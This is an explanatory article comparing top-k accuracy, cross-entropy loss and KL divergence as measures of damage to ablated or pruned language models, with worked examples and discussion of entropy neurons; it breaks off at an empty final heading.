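# Top-k accuracy and cross-entropy loss as measures of damage to ablated language models

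## What do top-k accuracy and cross-entropy loss measure in an ablated model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers often ablate such models, which means they switch off or permanently delete some components, and then measure the damage. They mostly use two measures. Top-k accuracy is the share of positions in a text at which the actual next token is among the model's k most probable tokens. Cross-entropy loss, or loss for short, measures how little probability the model gave the actual next token, on average over the same positions.

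In *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models* (2021), Inan, Ramadan and colleagues describe top-k accuracy and perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy loss, as the two common measures of a language model's quality. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026), Faumi and Sumanathilaka observe that researchers still judge pruned models almost entirely by accuracy and perplexity. In pruning research, however, accuracy often means the share of benchmark questions a model answers correctly.

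Both measures use the same list of token probabilities. Top-k accuracy depends only on the actual token's rank in that list, while cross-entropy loss depends only on its probability, so damage can change one measure and leave the other almost unchanged.

### From logits to a score

A language model first computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

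p(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax exponentiates these to get about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, then divides each by their sum, about 7.5. The resulting probabilities, 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, are the next-token distribution. A larger logit always gives a larger probability, so softmax keeps the tokens in the same order. Real vocabularies are much larger. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens.

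To score a model on a fixed text, a researcher gives it the true beginning of the text, records the distribution it predicts for the next token, and checks which token actually follows. The researcher then moves one position along and repeats this, always giving the model the true text rather than its own predictions. This method is called teacher forcing, which *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) credits to Williams and Zipser (1989), and developers also use it to train language models. In ordinary use, a model continues from its own earlier tokens, so a wrong token stays in the context of everything after it. This difference could matter a lot for a damaged model, because teacher forcing returns it to the true text after every mistake.

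Top-k accuracy and loss are both teacher-forced scores. Write w₁ … wₙ for the n tokens to score, p(wₜ) for the probability the model gives to wₜ after the true tokens before it, and rank(wₜ) for that token's place in the vocabulary, counting from the most probable. Then:

top-k accuracy = (number of positions where rank(wₜ) ≤ k) / n

loss = −(1/n) Σₜ ln p(wₜ)

perplexity = exp(loss)

The loss is in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm. Inan and colleagues use base-2 logarithms and compute perplexity as 2 raised to the power of the loss, which changes the value of the loss but not the perplexity.

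The name "cross-entropy" comes from a more general formula, −Σ y(w) ln p(w), which compares a target distribution y with a predicted distribution p over the whole vocabulary. When the target is a real text, y is 1 for the token that follows and 0 for the others, so the sum reduces to the term for that token.

To see how the scores are calculated, suppose a model is given the context "So long and thanks" and the text continues "for all the fish", with one token per word. The probabilities and ranks in this example are invented.

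| Actual next token | Probability | Rank | In top 1? | In top 3? | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| for | 0.80 | 1 | yes | yes | 0.223 |
| all | 0.44 | 1 | yes | yes | 0.821 |
| the | 0.30 | 2 | no | yes | 1.204 |
| fish | 0.002 | 40 | no | no | 6.215 |

Top-1 accuracy is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and top-3 accuracy is 75%. The loss is the average of the last column, 2.116 nats. The perplexity is e to that power, about 8.3, the same as for a uniform guess among roughly eight tokens. The word "fish" accounts for 73% of the total loss, but in top-3 accuracy it counts as one miss out of four, whether it ranks 4th or 40,000th.

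Accuracy ranges from 0 to 1, while loss has a minimum of 0 and no upper limit. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats. A damaged model can have a higher loss than that if it puts nearly all its probability on wrong tokens.

Intact models are far from perfect on both measures. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, July 2024) reports scores for two of them on 100,000 tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of English text. Meta's OPT 1.3B had a top-1 accuracy of 55.05% and a loss of 2.24. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had 60.05% and 1.89. Their most probable token was therefore wrong at about 40% to 45% of positions before any ablation, and damage appears as a drop in accuracy from this baseline.

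The exact gap between those two models doesn't mean much, because perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexity only between models that use the same tokenizer. An ablated model keeps the original model's tokenizer, so this caveat doesn't apply when comparing it with the original.

The choice of k is less settled. Inan and colleagues tie it to the application, with top-1 accuracy for a feature that completes sentences in emails and both top-1 and top-3 for a phone keyboard that offers several words. An ablation experiment has no user interface to base this choice on. Pochinkov and colleagues used top-1 accuracy.

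The two measures also require different amounts of information. Top-1 accuracy needs only one guess per position, while loss needs a probability for the actual token, fixed before that token is revealed. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people with models. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities at every word, so in one experiment people guessed only the single most likely next token. They did worse than every model tested, including one with only 125 million parameters. A separate experiment estimated human perplexity indirectly from people's judgements of relative likelihood.

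### What researchers remove, and what they put in its place

Most language models today are transformers, which pass a vector for each position through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a block of neurons (the MLP) that works on one position at a time. Heads and neurons add their outputs to the position's vector, which is called the residual stream. Later layers take this vector as input, and the model computes its logits from the vector after the last layer.

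Ablation replaces the output of one component of a model with an uninformative value and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The component can be a neuron, an attention head, a layer, or a direction in the space of activations (the numbers a component outputs for a given input), as Li and Janson (2024) explain in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

The simplest way to ablate a component is to replace its output with zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be the component's neutral state. Many researchers therefore use the mean, the component's average output over a reference set of texts. Others use the component's output on a different input, which is called resampling. Pochinkov and colleagues proposed peak ablation, which uses the most common value. They sort a neuron's activations into narrow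 bins and fix the neuron at the midpoint of the fullest bin. Li and Janson use gradient descent, starting from the mean, to search for the constant that does the least harm.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can hurt a model. In deletion, the model loses information that the component carried about the input. In what they call spoofing, the new value misleads later layers, either because it makes the input look like a different one or because it conflicts with the remaining components in a way that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion reflects what the component was contributing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) raises the same objection to zeroing in particular, since zeroing a component irrelevant to a task can still disrupt later components that the task needs.

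The second effect can be the larger one. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, replacing it with the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero. The rise in loss after ablation therefore depends on the replacement value, and a report of the rise is incomplete without that value.

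Pruning is a permanent form of ablation that removes weights, neurons, heads or layers. Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights, the numbers a model learns in training, anywhere in the model. Structured pruning deletes whole neurons or heads. Faumi and Sumanathilaka used structured pruning, setting to zero the weights that lead into and out of a neuron or head. This removes its contribution to the residual stream, as zero ablation would. They pruned either the components with the smallest weights or, as a control, components chosen at random.

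More elaborate methods exist for removing single weights. *ROSE* (2026) tests a new one against Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input, and SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones. Unlike ablation, SparseGPT partly repairs the model, so the score reflects both the damage and the repair.

People ablate models for different reasons, and they want different things from the measurements. Engineers prune a model to make it smaller and cheaper to run, and they hope to see as little damage as possible. The *ROSE* experiments, on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, measure damage mainly by perplexity, but also use seven common-sense benchmarks. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) reports perplexity on three text collections after the removal of 3, 6, 9 and 12 whole layers.

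Interpretability researchers ablate part of a model to find out what it does, and they look for damage to one ability that leaves the others intact. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that disabling five of more than a thousand attention heads made a model's performance in mathematics collapse, while its general knowledge and fluency survived.

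A third group of studies tries to remove a skill from a model. *LLM Modularity*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, pruned models to remove their ability to write code while keeping their other abilities, and scored the result by prediction accuracy "instead of using loss directly". *SCALPEL* (2026) has the same aim but makes small trained changes to the weights instead of pruning. In these studies, a good result is a large drop in performance on one kind of text and hardly any on another, so judging the result requires comparing the two drops.

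### The text or the original model as the standard

The measures so far compare the ablated model's predictions with the actual next token. Other measures compare them with the model's predictions before ablation. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call the first kind capability metrics, giving accuracy and perplexity as examples, and the second kind distance metrics.

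The main distance metric is the KL divergence. If P is the original model's next-token distribution at some position and Q is the damaged model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln( P(w) / Q(w) )

with the sum over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Researchers average it over many positions; Dutta and colleagues average over every token of every answer option in a multiple-choice dataset. The order of the two models matters, because the original's probabilities do the weighting, and tokens that the original thought very unlikely count for little unless the damaged model makes them rarer still by an enormous factor.

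The textbook distribution above shows how the two standards differ. Suppose an ablation swaps the first two probabilities, so that "all" falls from 0.44 to 0.33 and "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.44. If the text continues with "all", the damaged model loses a correct top-1 prediction and its loss at that position rises by 0.288 nats. If the text continues with "the", the model gains a correct prediction and its loss falls by the same amount. The KL divergence is 0.032 nats in both cases because it does not depend on which word comes next in the text.

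KL divergence is the average rise in loss on text that the original model would generate. In this example, if the next token were drawn from the original model's distribution, the loss would rise by 0.288 with probability 0.44 and fall by 0.288 with probability 0.33. The expected change is 0.032, which equals the KL divergence. On text written by people, the average rise can be larger or smaller than the KL divergence, or even negative.

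Other distance measures are cruder but easier to picture. The flip rate is the share of positions where the most probable token changes. Total variation is the amount of probability that moves between tokens, which is 0.11 here.

Dutta and colleagues prefer to measure a compressed model's distance from the original model because compression is meant to produce a drop-in replacement, and a model that gives different answers isn't one, even if it gets just as many right. Li and Janson also score against the original model, because they want to explain how a particular model arrives at its predictions, the wrong ones as much as the right ones. They note that scoring against the correct labels is a common alternative.

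Neither argument helps someone who wants to know whether the damaged model still performs well. A distance measure would count an ablation as harmful even if it corrected one of the original model's mistakes. A researcher can compute loss from the damaged model and a text alone, whereas KL divergence also requires the original model's full distribution at every position in the text.

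## What can change in a model's predictions without changing its top-k accuracy?

An ablation can change a model's next-token distribution a great deal without moving the actual next token into or out of the top k. Tokens inside the top k can trade places, and so can tokens outside it. Probability can move between tokens as long as the actual token stays on its side of the cutoff. The whole distribution can also become sharper or flatter, as it does when someone changes the temperature. (Separately, an average over many positions stays the same when a model loses some correct predictions and gains equally many new ones.)

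### Equal accuracy, higher loss

Suppose a vocabulary has only four tokens, and the original model and an ablated model give them the probabilities below at some position. Suppose also that the original model's probabilities are correct, so A comes next 40% of the time, B 30%, and so on.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Top-1 accuracy | Top-3 accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 40% | 90% | 1.28 |
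| Ablated | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 40% | 90% | 2.06 |

Both models rank A first, so both have a top-1 accuracy of 40%. Both have A, B and C as their top three, which gives 90%. (C and D tie in the ablated model, and the 90% assumes that the evaluation code ranks C third. With D third it would be 80%.) The expected losses are:

original: −(0.40 ln 0.40 + 0.30 ln 0.30 + 0.20 ln 0.20 + 0.10 ln 0.10) = 1.28

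ablated: −(0.40 ln 0.90 + 0.30 ln 0.04 + 0.20 ln 0.03 + 0.10 ln 0.03) = 2.06

When A comes next, the ablated model has a lower loss than the original, 0.11 nats against 0.92. But 60% of the time another token comes next, and then the ablated model's loss is 3.2 or 3.5 nats. Its average loss is therefore higher than the ln 4, or 1.39 nats, of a uniform guess among the four tokens, even though its accuracy is the same as the original's.

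How the system picks tokens determines whether a user would notice the change. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so both models write A. If the top token stayed the same at every position, they would write identical text. With sampling, which draws each token at random according to the probabilities, the original would write B, C or D 60% of the time and the ablated model 10%. Over ten such positions, the chance of writing A every time is about 0.01% for the original and 35% for the ablated model.

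The same split appears in speculative decoding, a technique for generating text faster in which a smaller draft model proposes tokens and a larger model checks them. Felicio (2026) explains in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that the larger model accepts a greedy draft token exactly when both models have the same most probable token. It accepts a sampled token with a probability of one minus the total variation, which is 0.50 in this example. If the ablated model drafted for the original, the original would accept every greedy token and half of the sampled ones.

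### Strictly proper scoring rules

Top-k accuracy is not a strictly proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (technical report 2005; journal article 2007), Gneiting and Raftery call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

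Cross-entropy loss is strictly proper, meaning that only a forecast matching the text's true frequencies minimizes the expected loss. In the example, that minimum is 1.28 nats. Any other forecast's expected loss is higher by the KL divergence between the true frequencies and the forecast, which is 0.78 nats for the ablated model.

Top-1 accuracy, which Gneiting and Raftery call the zero-one score, is proper but not strictly proper. No forecast can beat 40% here, so a forecaster gains nothing by moving B ahead of A. But every forecast that ranks A first has the same expected score, whether it gives A a probability of 0.26 or 0.9999. For larger k, every forecast that ranks the k most likely tokens highest has the same expected score. In *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, Resin (2023) describes accuracy as a sound way to judge a forecaster who only has to name the most likely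 outcome, and treats giving probabilities as a different task.

Resin also proposes a middle way, scoring the top k tokens together with their probabilities. The method spreads the leftover probability evenly over all unlisted tokens and then applies a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. The Brier score sums the squared differences between each token's forecast probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the others, so lower is better. In the example, reporting only each model's top token and that token's probability at each position is enough to show the damage, because the expected Brier score is 0.72 for the original model and 1.05 for the ablated one.

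*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) applies this theory to language models and calls propriety essential for evaluating probabilistic models as well as training them. Top-k accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. It never scores a wrong distribution above the right one, but it often gives both the same score.

### Changes of temperature

A temperature T enters the softmax as a divisor of every logit:

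p(i) = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T)

Dividing all logits by the same positive number, called the temperature, doesn't change their order, so top-k accuracy stays the same for every k. The next table shows the original model from the example at four temperatures. In every row, top-1 accuracy is 40%, top-2 is 70% and top-3 is 90%.

| Temperature | A | B | C | D | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.723 | 0.229 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 1.78 |
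| 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.300 | 0.133 | 0.033 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.163 | 1.30 |

The loss is lowest at a temperature of 1, where the forecast matches the text. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution and raise the loss slowly, but never above 1.39. Overconfidence can raise the loss far more, because as the temperature approaches 0, B, C and D are left with almost no probability and the loss grows without limit.

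An ablation could change the temperature by different amounts at different positions, sharpening a model's predictions at some and flattening them at others, without changing top-k accuracy. The flip rate doesn't measure these changes either, since, as Felicio points out, dividing both models' logits by a temperature leaves every flip unchanged.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some components of real models work almost like a temperature control. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studied a small group of last-layer neurons that earlier researchers had named entropy neurons. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. In the example, the original model's distribution has an entropy of 1.28 nats and the ablated model's has 0.43.

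Entropy neurons affect the output indirectly, through the transformer's final LayerNorm. This step divides the residual stream vector by the standard deviation of its entries, and the unembedding matrix then turns the result into logits. In GPT-2 Small the vector has 768 entries, and about a dozen directions in that space have almost no influence on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively into those directions. Their output makes the vector longer, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number. All the logits then shrink together, which flattens the distribution but keeps the ranking nearly the same.

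Stolfo and colleagues tested this by mean-ablating neurons in GPT-2 Small on 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the average absolute change in loss with LayerNorm's divisor free to vary, and again with it held fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They also ablated last-layer neurons in the larger LLaMA2 7B on 4,000 tokens, and found a group that changed the entropy of the output but rarely changed the most probable token. Top-1 accuracy alone would therefore show almost no damage from removing these neurons.

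One neuron in GPT-2 Small has a particularly large effect when text repeats. In an experiment, the model received 100 tokens and then the same 100 tokens again. It becomes very confident during the second pass because it can copy from the first. Capping this neuron at its average activation from the first pass reduced entropy by up to 70%. On phrases that happened to repeat in ordinary web text, the reduction was up to 20%. The neuron normally raises the loss a little where the model's top token is right, and it prevents very large losses where the model is confidently wrong.

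Entropy neurons act less like a temperature in some models. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. The same paper describes another group, token frequency neurons, which shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This shift differs from token to token, so it can change the ranking as well as the confidence.

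A later paper, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), supports the basic mechanism. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced LayerNorm's varying divisor with a constant throughout GPT-2, retraining the model briefly as they went. This should disable entropy neurons if they work through LayerNorm, and ablating the three strongest ones in GPT-2 Medium did indeed no longer affect the loss. The average entropy of that model's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 0.02 to 0.034. Its loss on held-out web text was only 0.025 nats higher than that of a copy retrained with LayerNorm in place. Baroni and colleagues suspect that disabling these neurons isn't the only cause of the overconfidence, since the increase was so large.

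Ablating entropy neurons has little effect on ranking, but it does sometimes change a model's top answer. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement such as "Paris is the capital of Italy", followed by the start of the same sentence, and recorded the greedy answer. They then mean-ablated 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5. When the model had first answered with the false statement or with the fact it had learned, its answer stayed in the same category 99.5% of the time. When it had answered with neither, ablation moved 2.5% of the answers to the false statement, compared with 0.3% for random sets of 12 neurons. In Llama-3-8B, ablating entropy neurons moved 6.2% of such answers to the false statement. These prompts set two answers against each other, so one would expect a change in confidence to bring some change in ranking.

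Entropy neurons are only part of how models regulate confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, so these neurons cannot explain why the two versions differ in confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes the way entropy neurons adjust output probabilities from the confidence that a model expresses in words.

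### Near-ties that count as full misses

Top-k accuracy can also change when the predictions barely do. Suppose the original model gives token A a probability of 0.401 and token B 0.399, and an ablation swaps the two. If A comes next, a correct top-1 prediction becomes a miss, while the loss rises by only 0.005 nats. A similarly small change can turn a correct prediction into a miss at any k by moving the actual next token from rank k to rank k+1.

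Exact ties are common enough to matter. Felicio ran models in a 16-bit number format that rounds logits to steps of 0.0625 to 0.25. Two tokens then tied exactly for first place in 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy steps, with a median of 1.16%. These ties accounted for most of the flips at the smallest perturbations, so Felicio recomputed the logits in a 32-bit format before analysing the gap between the top two tokens. Gneiting and Raftery's definition of the zero-one score avoids the problem by dividing the credit among tied outcomes. Dividing the credit in the same way would give the ablated model in the A/B/C/D example a top-3 accuracy of 85%.

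Swapping near-tied tokens affects average accuracy less than it affects a single prediction. When A and B are almost equally likely to come next, an ablation that swaps their ranks gains a correct prediction nearly as often as it loses one. In the example above, if the text follows the original model's probabilities, expected top-1 accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. Such swaps hardly matter over 100,000 tokens, but they can decide the result of a test with a few dozen prompts.

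### What a low loss guarantees

Loss and accuracy are not independent, because a token outside the top k cannot have a high probability. At least k other tokens have a probability as large as its own, and all of them together cannot exceed 1. So its probability is at most 1/(k+1), and its contribution to the loss is at least ln(k+1). Tokens inside the top k contribute at least 0. Averaging over all positions gives

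loss ≥ (1 − top-k accuracy) × ln(k+1)

or, rearranged,

top-k accuracy ≥ 1 − loss / ln(k+1)

A low enough loss therefore guarantees a high accuracy, but the guarantee is weak at the losses language models typically have. For k = 1, the bound is above zero only if the loss is below ln 2, or 0.69 nats. OPT 1.3B had a loss of 2.24 in the experiments of Pochinkov and colleagues. At that loss, the bound guarantees a top-10 accuracy of at least 7% and a top-100 accuracy of at least 51%, whereas the model's measured top-1 accuracy was 55%.

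The bound also applies to the level of the loss, not to changes in it, so accuracy can fall a lot when the loss rises only slightly. Suppose A comes next at every position in a text, and a model always gives A a probability of 0.501 and B a probability of 0.499. Swapping those probabilities lowers top-1 accuracy from 100% to 0% but raises the loss only from 0.691 to 0.695.

Such a collapse cannot happen if the text follows the original model's probabilities. Call the original model's top k tokens S and the damaged model's top k tokens S′. The damaged model gives S′ at least as much probability as S, and the two models' probabilities for any set of tokens differ by at most the total variation. Expected top-k accuracy can therefore fall by at most twice the total variation, which is at most √(2 × KL divergence). If the KL divergence is 0.01 nats, expected accuracy can fall by at most about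 14 percentage points.

*On the Consistency of Top-k Surrogate Losses* (2019) explains that training cannot minimise top-k error directly, because the error jumps at the cutoff and has a gradient of zero everywhere else. Developers instead minimise a smoother quantity such as cross-entropy. *Cardinality-Aware Set Prediction and Top-k Classification* (2024) proves bounds, for every k, on how far top-k error can be from its best value when the loss is close to its own. The 2019 paper cautions that minimising cross-entropy does not always lead to the best top-k predictions when models are restricted to linear functions. So when a model cannot represent the true distribution, the version with the lowest loss may not have the highest top-k accuracy.

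High top-k accuracy puts almost no limit on the cross-entropy loss. If top-1 accuracy is exactly 100%, the loss can be no higher than that of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, because the most probable token always has at least an equal share of the probability. A single miss removes that limit, and for k above 1 even perfect accuracy sets none, since the correct token can rank second with a probability of one in a billion or less.

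### The choice of k

Changing k moves the cutoff, so it also changes which differences in the predictions leave the score the same. The table uses the A/B/C/D example again and adds two ablations that only swap a pair of probabilities.

| Model | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 70% | 90% | 1.28 |
| A and C swapped | 20% | 50% | 90% | 1.42 |
| C and D swapped | 40% | 70% | 80% | 1.35 |
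| Ablated, with A at 0.90 | 40% | 70% | 90% | 2.06 |

Swapping A and C changes what the model writes under greedy decoding and halves its top-1 accuracy, but top-3 accuracy stays at 90%. Swapping C and D lowers top-3 accuracy but leaves top-1 accuracy unchanged. Top-k accuracy misses damage to the model's second and third choices when k is small, and changes to its first choice when k is large. When k equals the vocabulary size, every model has 100% accuracy.

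The bound has a similar trade-off. Raising k raises ln(k+1), so the guarantee extends to higher losses, but it guarantees less about the model.

Reporting top-k accuracy at several values of k helps reveal changes in how the model ranks tokens. Top-1, top-10 and top-100 accuracy together give a rough picture of where the actual tokens rank, and all values of k together give the full distribution of their ranks. Even the full distribution would not distinguish the first and last rows of the table, because no set of k values can detect a change in confidence that leaves the ranking the same.

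### The case for accuracy

For some purposes, ignoring confidence is an advantage. Top-1 accuracy is the fraction of positions in the test text where greedy decoding would choose the right token. If a system always uses the most probable token, changing the temperature doesn't affect its output, so it shouldn't affect a measure of that output either. This argument applies only to k = 1. It is also weaker for models that people normally sample from, and Felicio notes that models without assistant training tend to loop under greedy decoding.

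A pure change of temperature is also easy to undo, because the user can divide the logits by a corrective number. The ablated model with A at 0.90 is close to this case. Dividing its logits by about 4.5 lowers the loss from 2.06 to 1.33, just above the original's 1.28. Most of the rise in loss therefore came from overconfidence that a single constant can correct, and the unchanged accuracy was a fair sign that the model still ranked the most likely token first. But the same constant has to be used for the whole text, so it could not repair an ablation that sharpened some predictions and flattened others.

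Accuracy is also easier to interpret. A fall from 55% to 50% means one fewer correct prediction in every twenty, while few people have an intuition for a rise of 0.2 nats. And because each position scores either 0 or 1, a few extreme positions cannot dominate the result. Baroni and colleagues' largest model, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm, had a mean loss of 130 on the Pile, compared with 2.44 for the original, though its median loss was 1.09, compared with 1.01. They trace the difference in means to extreme overconfidence on a very small number of sequences. When they removed sequences containing tokens that never appeared in the retraining data, the mean losses were 2.40 and 2.37. So few sequences in ten million tokens could not have visibly changed top-1 accuracy. Accuracy's fixed range keeps it stable while the damage is small, but becomes a drawback once most of a model is gone and accuracy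 is near its floor.

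## What can cross-entropy loss hide?

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the actual next token, so an ablation could ruin the model's other predictions at a position without changing the loss there. If the actual token keeps a probability of 0.3, the loss is the same whether the model spreads the other 0.7 over sensible alternatives or puts it all on nonsense.

This objection is right about a single position but much weaker for a long text, because the alternatives at one position are the actual tokens at other, similar positions. Write P for the text's own distribution (how often each token would follow a given context) and Q for the model's. The expected loss in that context is

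−Σ P(w) ln Q(w) = −Σ P(w) ln P(w) + Σ P(w) ln( P(w) / Q(w) )

The expected cross-entropy loss is the entropy of the text, which no model can change, plus KL(P‖Q), where P is the true distribution of the next token and Q is the model's prediction. An ablation that takes probability away from any plausible next token tends to raise the KL term, and therefore the expected loss.

The entropy is the same before and after an ablation, so it cancels when a researcher subtracts one loss from the other. With Q for the original model and Q′ for the ablated one,

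expected rise in loss = KL(P‖Q′) − KL(P‖Q)

Nobody knows the exact entropy of English, so we can't tell how much of a loss of 2.24 nats comes from the model's errors. An expected rise of 0.2 nats after ablation comes entirely from the model. But an expected rise of zero means only that the original and ablated models are equally far from the text, and they may be wrong in different ways. If A and B each come next half the time, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.714 nats, and so does a model that gives them 0.4 and 0.6.

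The reply also depends on having enough text. Suppose token A comes next 99% of the time and token B 1%, the original model predicts these probabilities exactly, and an ablation cuts B's probability to 0.01%. The loss falls by 0.01 nats whenever A comes next and rises by 4.6 nats whenever B does, for an expected rise of 0.036 nats per position. In a test with 50 such positions, there is a 60% chance that B never appears, in which case the ablation seems to have improved the model. With 1,000 positions, that chance is below one in 20,000.

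Most long contexts occur only once in any test set, so the loss in each is measured on a single next token. The average over 100,000 different contexts can still be a good estimate of the average expected loss, because the random variation in next tokens mostly averages out. But a single token is little evidence of the damage in a particular context, such as a prompt that a researcher cares about. KL divergence from the original model avoids this problem because it does not depend on which token comes next.

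### A new first choice at almost no cost

Suppose the original model gives A a probability of 0.41 and B 0.40, the text follows these probabilities, and an ablation swaps them. Under greedy decoding the model now writes B where it used to write A. The expected loss rises by

0.41 ln(0.41/0.40) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.41) = 0.01 × ln(0.41/0.40) ≈ 0.00025 nats

If the same thing happened at every position in a text, perplexity would rise by 0.025%, even though every greedy choice would have changed. Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Divergent Token Metrics*: for any text and any tolerance, however small, there are two sets of logits whose perplexities differ by less than the tolerance but whose greedy outputs differ at every token. They consider this a serious problem in practice, because a single different token can change everything the model writes after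 it.

The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often compression causes it. The loss accurately reflects the quality of the predictions here, since B was almost as good a guess as A, but it is a poor guide to whether the model will still write the same text.

The loss rises so little because expected loss is flat near its minimum. A small shift in the logits changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to the shift, but, as Felicio explains, the KL divergence grows with the square of the shift. So a model close to the text's distribution can change noticeably before its loss does. For example, Baroni and colleagues found that ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of its predictions by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%.

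### What the average leaves out

The loss at a single position can be very sensitive to damage there, but researchers report the average over thousands of positions. The table shows three ways an ablation could change the loss on a 1,000-token text, all with the same mean.

| Change in loss | Mean | Median | Mean absolute change | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token rises by 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
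| One token rises by 10, the rest stay the same | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 100 tokens rise by 1, 900 fall by 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 0.19 | 1 |

If the original loss was 2.24, the perplexity rises from 9.39 to 9.49 in all three cases. In the first, every actual token becomes 1% less likely, which hardly anyone would notice. In the second, one token becomes 22,000 times less likely. If that token is the dose in a prescription, the text around it is of little use. In the third, a tenth of the tokens become much harder to predict, but small improvements on the rest offset almost all of the increase in average loss.

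The mean absolute change, which Stolfo and colleagues used for the neurons they studied, shows the cancellation in the third case but doesn't distinguish the first two. The largest rise distinguishes all three, though in a real text it may reflect one odd token. A histogram of the per-token changes would be better than any single number.

Compression does concentrate its effects on a few tokens in some kinds of text. Felicio measured this with a ratio that equals 1 when every token has the same KL divergence and falls as the divergence gathers on fewer tokens. The median was 0.75 on natural text and 0.38 on grade-school maths problems, where models are nearly certain of most tokens. If all the divergence sat evenly on some fraction of the tokens, the ratio would be the square root of that fraction, so these values correspond to about 56% and 14% of tokens. (They describe divergence from the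 original model, which need not match the rise in loss token by token.)

Improvements on some texts can also cancel out damage on others. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. It compares ways to compensate for pruning half the experts in a model called Moonlight. On two collections of web text, rerouting tokens recovered 18% and 15% of the damage left after replacing the missing experts with a constant. On WikiText, which comes from Wikipedia, rerouting made perplexity worse, so the average effect across all three collections could be near zero.

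Average cross-entropy loss can hide a large error at one position if the text is long enough. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove this for a model that has to copy a string of bits. Suppose the model copies a very long string correctly and with confidence. For transformers with the usual kinds of position encoding, changing one bit of a long enough input hardly changes the predictions, so the model writes the old bit where it should write the new one. Yet the average loss on the changed string approaches the average loss on the original as the length grows. If the model gave the new bit a probability of one in a million and predicted every other bit correctly with certainty, the average loss over 1,000 bits would be 0.014 nats.

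They also tried this on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, with a string of zeros and the same string ending in a one. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final one collapsed while the two average losses drew closer together. The results were noisy, partly because Gemma sometimes predicted an early end to the string. Top-1 accuracy has the same weakness because it is also an average, so a model that gets 999 of 1,000 bits right scores 99.9%.

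Because loss has no upper limit, a few tokens with very high loss can also dominate the mean, as they did in GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm. So the mean alone can make severe local damage look like mild damage everywhere, or make a model that works on nearly every text look ruined.

### Rare tokens in long texts

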